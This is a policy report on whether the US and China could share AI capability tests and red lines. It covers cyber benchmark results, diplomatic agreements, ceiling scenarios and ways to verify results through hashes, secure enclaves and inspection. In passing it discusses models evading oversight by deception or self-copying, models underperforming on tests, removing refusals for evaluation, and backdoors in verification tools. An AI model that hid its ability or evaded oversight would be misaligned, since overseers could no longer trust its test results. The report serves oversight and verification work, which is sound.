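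In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.2's successor because of cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A leading Chinese developer was therefore willing to delay a release because of a model's cyber abilities, even though no international rule required it.

### Chinese tests of American models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from both countries at least twice. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one from the French company Mistral. It places none of them in the red zone of the laboratory's framework, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling. Most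 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

For the cyber test, the laboratory ran Cybench, which American researchers and the Network also use, on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. DeepSeek R1-0528 came first with 25%, ahead of three American models on 22.5%, but the gap is one puzzle out of 40, so the ranking means little. The models mostly solved puzzles that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less, though OpenAI's o4-mini solved one that had taken people more than two hours.

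The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), introduced a more realistic cyber test with 32 simulated environments. Some had a single vulnerable computer. Others mixed vulnerable machines with safe ones, required an attacker to move from one machine to the next, or put a firewall in the way. Models had up to five attempts at each environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max with 0.190. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.161, behind three Chinese models.

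No model completed the longest attack, which chained three flaws across two networks. This result will go out of date quickly, because the laboratory stopped adding models in January 2026 and so did not test Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived in April.

The firewall results are inconsistent. According to the text, no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the table of scores shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 each getting past one. If the text is right, the scores of the two leaders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, fall to about 0.27 and 0.21. They would still rank ahead of Qwen3-max, but a threshold of 0.25 would catch GPT-5.2 only if the table is right.

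The 2026 report also drops the column in the 2025 overview table that assigned a risk zone to each kind of test. This makes the newer report more useful for comparing models but less useful for deciding what to do about them.

Even so, the two countries' testers broadly agree that American models were ahead in cyber. A state-backed Chinese laboratory placed two American models at the top of its own test, and CAISI also found that the best American models led. The Chinese result is more persuasive because it favors a rival country's models.

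### The same model, tested in Shanghai and Washington

The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI have both tested DeepSeek R1-0528 on Cybench. The model scored 25% in the Shanghai laboratory's test and 35.5% in CAISI's, a difference of nearly 90 points on CAISI's scale. If the two sides had drawn a line at 30%, the model would have crossed it only in CAISI's test.

The Shanghai team allowed each model one run per puzzle and at most 30 messages. In the Network's third exercise, successful attempts averaged 28 messages, so some needed more than 30. Those were different models and mostly easier puzzles, but the low limit could well have kept DeepSeek R1-0528 from solving a few puzzles. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the gap is only about four puzzles.

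Access is a harder problem than message limits. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. For its recent capability tests, it also had access to American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory reached closed American models through the companies' ordinary paid services. If Claude had refused to solve a puzzle in those tests, the refusal would have scored the same as an inability to solve it. Chinese tests of closed American models may therefore understate what those models can do, and better software won't fix that.

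Chinese researchers and Western officials already share some testing methods, with little help from diplomats. Chinese researchers use British software and the same puzzles as American officials, and CAISI runs its own agent tests in Inspect. But British and American testers ran the Network's newest joint tests of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly accepted a verdict from the other's testers. A common method might not be enough for Congress either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and it wants closer work with allies.

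A modest first step would be to settle the disagreement over DeepSeek R1-0528. The model's weights, the puzzles and the software are all public, so each side could run the model ten times on every puzzle with the same message limit, then publish its logs. Neither government would have much to lose from the result, because Cybench is now too easy to measure what the latest models can do.

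## What have rival states agreed, and why do they disagree on the rest?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They haven't agreed on a test, a score or a limit for any capability. Governments mainly agree about dangers from sources other than themselves, such as terrorists or a model that escapes control. They disagree when a limit would restrict what they can build.

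### The Seoul promise

Governments came closest to promising shared thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the point at which a leading AI model would pose severe risks unless someone took steps to reduce them. The United States signed the statement, but China took part in the summit without signing.

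The statement's two main examples of a severe risk are a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The signatories aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Paris summit produced no thresholds, and its declaration didn't promise any. The declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States had promised thresholds in a text it signed earlier.

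Companies did more to keep their commitments. At Seoul, 16 of them promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since done so, though their loose wording makes the policies hard to compare. The 16 also included the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

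American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but regular meetings didn't follow. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, President Trump and President Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

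The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials therefore led the talks, not the testers at CAISI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

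The formal agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are a few sentences long. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither mentions thresholds.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at their next meeting, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the only item on the public agenda that bears directly on a shared benchmark, and only the US has listed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement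 doesn't include it.

| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practice | Expected by Bessent | Not listed |
| Military decisions, after the November summit | Agreed that humans must be involved | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

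The difference in names comes from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, however, says "AI" throughout. Both governments seem to mean the same technology, so the mismatch does little harm in a dialogue, but it could do more in a binding agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a government could argue that a rule about it doesn't apply to a less capable model that breaks into company networks.

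### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour two days later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the round as scheduled for that month.

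The leaders' own conversation produced little that anyone could test. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026, a Danish newspaper report based on Reuters).

Bessent claimed a more specific result on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that the technology shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the last version, a commander could launch an operation and leave every strike to machines. A drone that an operator sends to hunt for radars would comply, even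 though it chooses its own targets. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions.

By late November the two governments had a dialogue and a promised incident channel, but there was no public evidence that they had exchanged any testing methods. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but observes that an incident channel only helps once something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next topic is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. A shared benchmark would be useful in that discussion.

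### Common ground on paper

Campaigners and scientists have gone further than governments. More than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, no such agreement exists. The possible red lines it lists include AI control of nuclear weapons, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

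Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed five lines together at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. The group included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Chinese colleague Andrew Yao. Under one of the lines, no AI system should be able, on its own, to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Some models may well have crossed this capability limit since then. The best ones take over simulated company networks without help, and OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems in July 2026. But nobody can be certain, because the scientists didn't attach a test or define a serious loss.

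The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, finds agreement among governments too. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the group identifies four risks that recur across different political systems:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems;
- help with biological and chemical weapons;
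- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale;
- highly autonomous systems that their operators can't predict or control.

GCSP introduces these as risks that "nobody disputes", but soon adds that the fourth is the most debated. The third isn't settled either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for persuasion and placed most models in its yellow zone, while Anthropic's four thresholds don't cover it. Some of the evidence for agreement also comes from organisations that can't speak for a state, such as the Shanghai laboratory and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The list is convincing evidence of shared worries, especially about biology, but weaker evidence that governments would accept limits.

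The group also suggests deciding which models need attention by combining a compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". The second condition would miss dangerous models that only match the state of the art. Suppose an American model crosses a dangerous line in April, and a Chinese open-weight model reaches the same level in October. The Chinese model is at least as dangerous, since anyone can download it, but it would not meet the condition. A fixed capability threshold would catch both models.

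National rules show that governments find uses of AI easiest to prohibit. In a study of twenty middle powers (influential countries that aren't superpowers), 90 of 127 prohibitions, or about 71%, applied to uses, 24 to capabilities and 13 to outcomes. The count gives minor and major rules equal weight, but the pattern makes sense because a government can ban the use of AI for a particular kind of surveillance without testing a model or arguing with its developer. Most middle powers have no leading AI company to protect, which might make them readier than the United States or China to limit capabilities. If even they mostly regulate uses, the two leaders will find it harder still to agree on a capability ceiling.

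### Who would accept a ceiling?

A ceiling affects the leading state first. In a hypothetical example, State A's best model scores 80 on a shared test of some dangerous capability, and State B's scores 60. The scale has no upper limit, and each state's models gain 10 points a year until they reach the agreed ceiling. The table shows how far ahead State A would be.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 70 | Ceiling of 90 |
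|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| After one year | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| After two years | 20 points | 0 | 10 points |
| After three years | 20 points | 0 | 0 |

If State A cares only about its lead, it refuses a ceiling of 70, because it would have to withdraw its best model at once and would lose its whole lead within a year. It might accept 90, which would not restrict it for a year, particularly if its leaders expect to lose their advantage anyway. State B would happily accept 70. It would also prefer 90 to no ceiling, unless it expects to overtake State A.

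Now suppose that any model scoring above 70 helps terrorists if the public can use it. Each state considers the expected damage as bad as losing 15 points of lead, whichever country made the model. Without a ceiling, State A has a 20-point lead but suffers the damage, so its position is worth 20 − 15 = 5. With a ceiling of 70, its position is worth 10, because it is still 10 points ahead and the damage disappears. State A should therefore accept the ceiling it refused before.

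A year later, however, State B has caught up. State A's position is now worth 0, compared with 5 if it had never agreed, so it has a reason to leave. It stays only if it thinks the damage is worse than losing its entire 20-point lead. State B has no reason to leave, because the ceiling brings it level with State A and spares it the damage too. A shared fear of terrorists can therefore make the lower ceiling acceptable. A ceiling of 90 would be pointless against terrorism, because models between 70 and 90 are already dangerous.

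State A would do better if the states limited the public to models scoring no more than 70 and allowed stronger ones for government agencies and vetted customers. State A would keep its 20-point lead and avoid the damage, so its position would be worth 20. State B would remain 20 points behind, but it would also be better off than without an agreement because it would avoid the same damage. Bessent's idea of keeping advanced models away from terrorists and Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations similarly restrict who can use a model.

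The real gap looks similar to the one in the example. If the ceiling in July 2026 had been an average of step 24 on "The Last Ones", it would have stopped the most capable US models but not Kimi K3.

American officials also talk much as State A would. In June Bessent said China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership.

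China fits the example less well. As the follower, it should be pressing for a low ceiling, but it doesn't seem to be. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). That may be Trump's own interpretation, since Xi urged safeguards at the summit (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). But a call for "human control" doesn't set a ceiling on what a model can do. China may expect to catch up without an agreement, it may not trust a test that American officials helped to write, and it may also want the capabilities for itself.

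### Capabilities that states want to keep

The three areas of dangerous capability differ in how much governments stand to lose from a limit. Biology is the easiest to agree on, because a limit on how much AI can help novices make biological weapons would take nothing away from a state that honours the Biological Weapons Convention.

Cyber is harder to agree on because intelligence services break into foreign networks, and the best models would make them better at it. GCSP notes that governments have documented hostile states using leading models to automate attacks. Both Seoul's example about weapons and Bessent's list of shared risks refer to non-state actors, which leaves each government free to use the same models against the other. Leaving out states probably made agreement possible, but it also means a joint cyber test would suit the threat from criminals better than the threat from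 rival spies.

Agreement on weapons is even harder. The United States has used AI to analyse potential targets in the war with Iran, and China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition leaves out most of what a military would want to build. Both states can endorse human control because the principle lets each decide how much control to require. A rule that gave officers at least ten minutes to check each target would be harder to agree on, since it could slow one side's forces more than the other's.

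### Scores as publicity

Both sides are also wary of a common test because governments and companies can use the results to sell products. A high score on a cyber range warns security officials of a danger, but it also signals quality to customers choosing a model for software work. A low score can be just as useful to a competitor. For example, American officials can help American companies by telling foreign buyers, accurately, that the Kimi K3 results show the Chinese model is weaker than American ones and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

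After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent similarly argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. When the commerce secretary presents CAISI's results as a contest with "adversary AI", Beijing has good reason to expect that the US would use a joint test in the same way. Washington could have the same worry about a Chinese report that ranked American models as the most capable of carrying out attacks.

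The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what to publish. They might both announce results on the same day, saying only whether a model crossed the line and not comparing countries. But officials would find it hard to stay silent about a result that made their own companies look good, and an independent researcher could often test the same models and publish a ranking anyway.

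### Open weights and chips

Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, while the strongest American models stay on company servers. A limit on public access, which was the best deal for State A in the example, therefore becomes less attractive to State B as its models improve. State B's companies can't publish models that score above 70, but State A's companies can still sell filtered access to a model that scores 80. State B's companies could also switch to selling access, but their customers could then no longer run and modify the models without permission, which is one of the products' main attractions.

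Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are out, so any test has to finish before publication. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. GCSP considers this a template that other governments could adapt. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model. A full 30-day test would have delayed publication by almost three weeks, in a market where open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

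The order also limits what the United States can offer. GCSP notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing, so it currently gives the federal government no general power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails a test. If China accepted a binding ceiling, it could reasonably ask how the United States would enforce its side of the agreement.

Beijing's most prominent public complaint is about hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A few days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China–US dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks") had accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology. It argues that cooperation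 should come first and that competition should stay within limits.

Washington treats chip controls as separate from agreements on AI, reasoning that a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions protects both countries, whichever has better chips. That reasoning is fair for accidents but less convincing for capability ceilings, because chips largely determine how quickly a country can reach one. A Chinese official could see a ceiling combined with chip controls as two American attempts to hold China back. An American official could reply that a ceiling without chip controls would give China time to catch up. Leaving chips out of the September talks made the first agreement possible, but they will be difficult to leave out if the talks move on to ceilings.

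### Does cooperation on testing leak an advantage?

Critics object even to a modest exchange of testing methods. Their best argument is that a good test also helps developers improve their models. Developers train a model partly by giving it tasks and rewarding success, which works best when a program can check the answers. ExploitBench would be almost ideal for this because its 16 milestones are scored automatically. If the United States gave China several hundred new tasks of that kind, Chinese companies could use them to train models that are better at cyberattacks. China would take the same risk if it gave its tasks to the United States.

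Elicitation methods are sensitive for a similar reason. They can improve a model's performance as much as a large increase in training compute, so a state that taught its rival its best methods could be giving away the equivalent of thousands of chips. But if it keeps those methods secret, the rival may test its own models badly and sincerely report that they are safe.

Results can also reveal weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, used this as an argument for dialogue. Chow quotes her in the South China Morning Post as saying that talks let Washington see where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are, and that a country which stays away can't understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it gives Chinese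 officials, who can read the same article, an equally good reason to share as little information as possible.

Supporters reply that much of what the two sides need to exchange is already public or harmless. Chinese researchers use British testing software and American puzzles, and CAISI downloads Chinese models without asking permission. Telling a rival how many attempts a model gets at a test question, or how to count a refusal, doesn't help the rival build a stronger model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. It judges areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm.

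According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thinks the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

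A stronger American objection is that talks would slow the United States while China carried on. This is a serious argument against a limit that nobody can verify, but a weak one against exchanging test methods, which doesn't require either country to pause anything. The Chinese objection that Washington would use the results as propaganda also applies mainly to publishing scores, and less to agreeing on how to produce them.

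The danger therefore depends on what the two sides share. Scoring rules, token budgets and results from open-weight models reveal almost nothing, and the proposed rerun of DeepSeek R1-0528 on Cybench would involve only these. New exploit tasks, the best elicitation tools and the questions in a good biology test are worth protecting. Each government could keep its own private and link the scores by testing the same open-weight models.

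That still leaves closed models, which matter most for a red line because they are usually the strongest. The Shanghai laboratory can't test an American company's unreleased model without access to it, and CAISI would have the same problem with a secret Chinese one. Either the rival's testers get access to the model, or the rival has to trust a result it couldn't produce itself.

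## How can a state prove a test result without giving away secrets?

Cryptography and special hardware can prove a good deal about a test result, such as which model and questions produced it. They can't yet convince a rival that distrusts the hardware's maker, and they can't show that the testers brought out everything the model could do.

The tester wants to keep its questions secret because they may be hazardous and because a developer who has seen them can train its next model on them. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter.

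Until recently, either the testers had to give the company their questions or the company had to give the testers its model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe this choice at Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Companies almost never hand over weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

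A rival state also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Models can perform below their true ability in tests, so the rival needs evidence that this one showed its full ability.

### Fingerprints published in advance

The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so a state can publish the string to identify the file without revealing its contents.

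Before a test, the state puts its questions, scoring rule, token budget and red line into one file. It adds a long random number so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents, then publishes the file's cryptographic fingerprint. After the test, it shows the file to a referee, who computes the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the state didn't rewrite the test after seeing the scores, and the referee doesn't have to take its word for that.

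A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the test was fair, or even that anyone ran it. A state could also publish fingerprints of ten tests and later reveal only the one with a convenient result, so an agreement should allow only one fingerprint per model. Once a state reveals the whole file, the questions can't be reused. To avoid this, the state can fingerprint each question separately and reveal only a few.

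In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) applies the same idea to the answers, so that anyone can take a sensitive test without receiving the answer key. Experts write questions and fingerprint their answers. An auditor passes the questions to other experts, who fingerprint their own answers, and keeps only the questions on which enough fingerprints agree. The auditor never sees a readable answer. Developers can then download the questions, fingerprint their model's answers and check them against the experts' fingerprints.

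The weakness is that an attacker can fingerprint one plausible answer after another until one matches. Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. That would discourage an amateur but not a state, because some questions have few possible answers. A question in the Virology Capabilities Test with ten true-or-false statements has only 1,024, so one core could try them all in about 17 hours, and a thousand cores would need about a minute.

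Answers therefore have to be obscure as well as short and exact, which rules out most questions about planning laboratory work. The questions also remain readable, so they could draw attention to dangerous topics. Above all, a developer can lie about the score. Bricman accepts that the method only helps people who want to know what their own model can do. A state could use it to test its own model on a rival's questions, but the rival could not rely on the score it reported.

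### Hardware that certifies what it ran

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that anyone can use to check the chip's digital signature. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. As each layer of software loads, the chip records its fingerprint, then signs the list of fingerprints, a process called attestation. Before sending any secrets, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has already inspected.

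*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to testing models. The developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and issues a certificate that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions. When customers later use the model, a second enclave loads it only if its fingerprint matches the public record. Each answer carries a certificate, so customers can confirm that it came from the tested model.

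Their prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because it ran on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the graphics chip that normally runs large models. Two later projects used Nvidia GPUs with built-in security features.

| | Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Google DeepMind pilot, 2026 | Nvidia speed test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters |
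| Hardware | Four processor cores | One H100 GPU | Four or eight B200 GPUs |
| Speed | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU | Not measured | About 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% on eight |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU | Not published | Not reported |

At the 2025 prototype's speed, one attempt at "The Last Ones" with the full budget of 100 million tokens would take about 21 months. The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, getting 51.4% compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. A state that tested only a compressed model could fail to notice that the full model is dangerous.

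The speed test comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they compared each model with and without protection on the same machine. Poor configuration reduced speed by 30–40%, so two states could get different speeds from identical hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

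The Google DeepMind pilot is the best evidence that the method works with real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers in its test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. So the pilot showed that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other, but nobody tried to convince a sceptical third party of a result.

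The test also relied on more trust than rival states have in each other. Some of Google's software was too hard to rewrite with open components, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. The test ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. A Chinese tester probably wouldn't accept this arrangement, nor would an American tester if the test ran in a Chinese company's cloud.

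Even with those gaps closed, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the protection would require the manufacturer and the cloud provider to conspire. That may reassure a company, but Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would order them to cooperate. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the make it trusts. But one compromised make is enough to leak the secrets, and an American company would have to load its weights onto a Chinese chip.

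Enclaves can also fail even if the manufacturer is honest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in another AI service built on enclaves, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking its fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used them to run harmful code while the certificate still looked correct.

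### Inspectors at a neutral site

States can replace some of this trust with physical control. The developer takes an encrypted copy of the model to a building in a third country, and the tester brings the questions. Engineers from both sides examine the computer, disconnect it from outside networks and watch the test. Only the agreed result leaves the building, and both sides then watch the engineers destroy the storage drives.

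This proves that a particular copy of a model got a particular score. Each side has to trust the host country, its own inspectors and the computer's supplier. To rely less on the supplier, the two states could buy several identical machines, choose one at random for the test and take the others apart. But a hidden flaw in the chip design would be in every machine, and taking the others apart might not reveal it.

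*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much heavier inspection. Under its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The aim is to stop the training of more powerful models, not to score existing ones. But the inspections would also address a problem that no test can, because a certificate covers only the model that a state submits, and the state could have a stronger one in a military data centre.

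Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weak points, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. A small site used only for testing would give away less than a working data centre. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a state could hide a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools, which would let it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

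### The right model at full strength

Proving that testers used the right model can conflict with testing it at full strength. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without guardrails. If the guardrails are separate filters, the tester can switch them off without changing the model's fingerprint. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse, removing the refusals takes more training, which produces new weights with a new fingerprint and nothing to connect them to the model that customers use.

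The protocol by Schnabl and colleagues offers a way around this. Their enclave can compress a model and certify that the small version came from the large one, and they say the same step could handle further training. An enclave could therefore remove the model's refusals itself and certify the fingerprints of both versions. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, so speed wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Neither team tried removing refusals this way.

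An enclave can also certify the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, but it can't certify that anybody tried hard. In a test between rivals, the developer's side usually wants a low score and the other side wants to find any danger, so the other side should control the prompts. The developer should have to supply at least the tools its customers get.

### One model, two states

Suppose that a company in State A wants to release a closed model. State B has 200 secret biology questions that a program can mark. The two states have agreed that any model with more than 100 right answers may go only to vetted customers. They could then proceed as follows:

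1. The states write down the token budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the limit of 100. Both sign the file.
2. State B publishes a fingerprint of each question with its answer. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights it plans to release.
3. Engineers from both states inspect a computer at a neutral site. Each state builds the open-source test software for itself, so that it knows which fingerprints to expect.
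4. The computer starts up and signs a list of the software it is running. Each state checks the list and stops the test if anything is wrong.
5. The company and State B send in their encrypted files. The enclave compares them with the published fingerprints, then makes a version of the model without refusals and certifies its origin.
6. State B's testers improve their prompts on a separate set of practice questions. They see the model's answers, but not its weights.
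7. The enclave runs the 200 questions and sends both states the same signed result, which is 112 right answers. It encrypts the full record so that opening it takes a key from each state.
8. The states pick 20 questions at random, and a small panel that both trust checks them and their answers.
9. After the release, State B buys access through a vetted customer. It checks that each answer's certificate carries the fingerprint from the start of the process.

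The enclave releases only a number because either side could hide code in its files that sends secrets out with the result. A number from 0 to 200 can carry less than one byte of hidden information, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bytes. State A's company may also want to hide parts of its software from State B. In the scheme by Trask and colleagues, it can if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

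The panel is needed because a secret test can contain mistakes that nobody outside would notice. If one answer in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 questions has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong answer. State B may have to replace those 20 questions afterwards, a tenth of its test.

A score above the line is more convincing than one below it. A model can hardly get 112 difficult questions right without the ability to answer them, unless the questions have leaked, and the company has no reason to cheat to get a score that leads to restrictions. A score of 60 could mean that the model is weak, that State B's testers wrote poor prompts, or that the model underperformed. States should therefore treat a score below the line as provisional and repeat the test when better methods appear.

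Human work would take up most of the time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic staff that used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public data as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test, with everyone on the same call. Human work was also the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilot, specifically legal agreements and code review. Two rival governments would probably need months the first time.

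These prototypes handled only sets of separate prompts. A cyber test would be harder to run this way because the enclave would have to contain the whole cyber range, which would give both sides more code to inspect.

### What to publish and what to withhold

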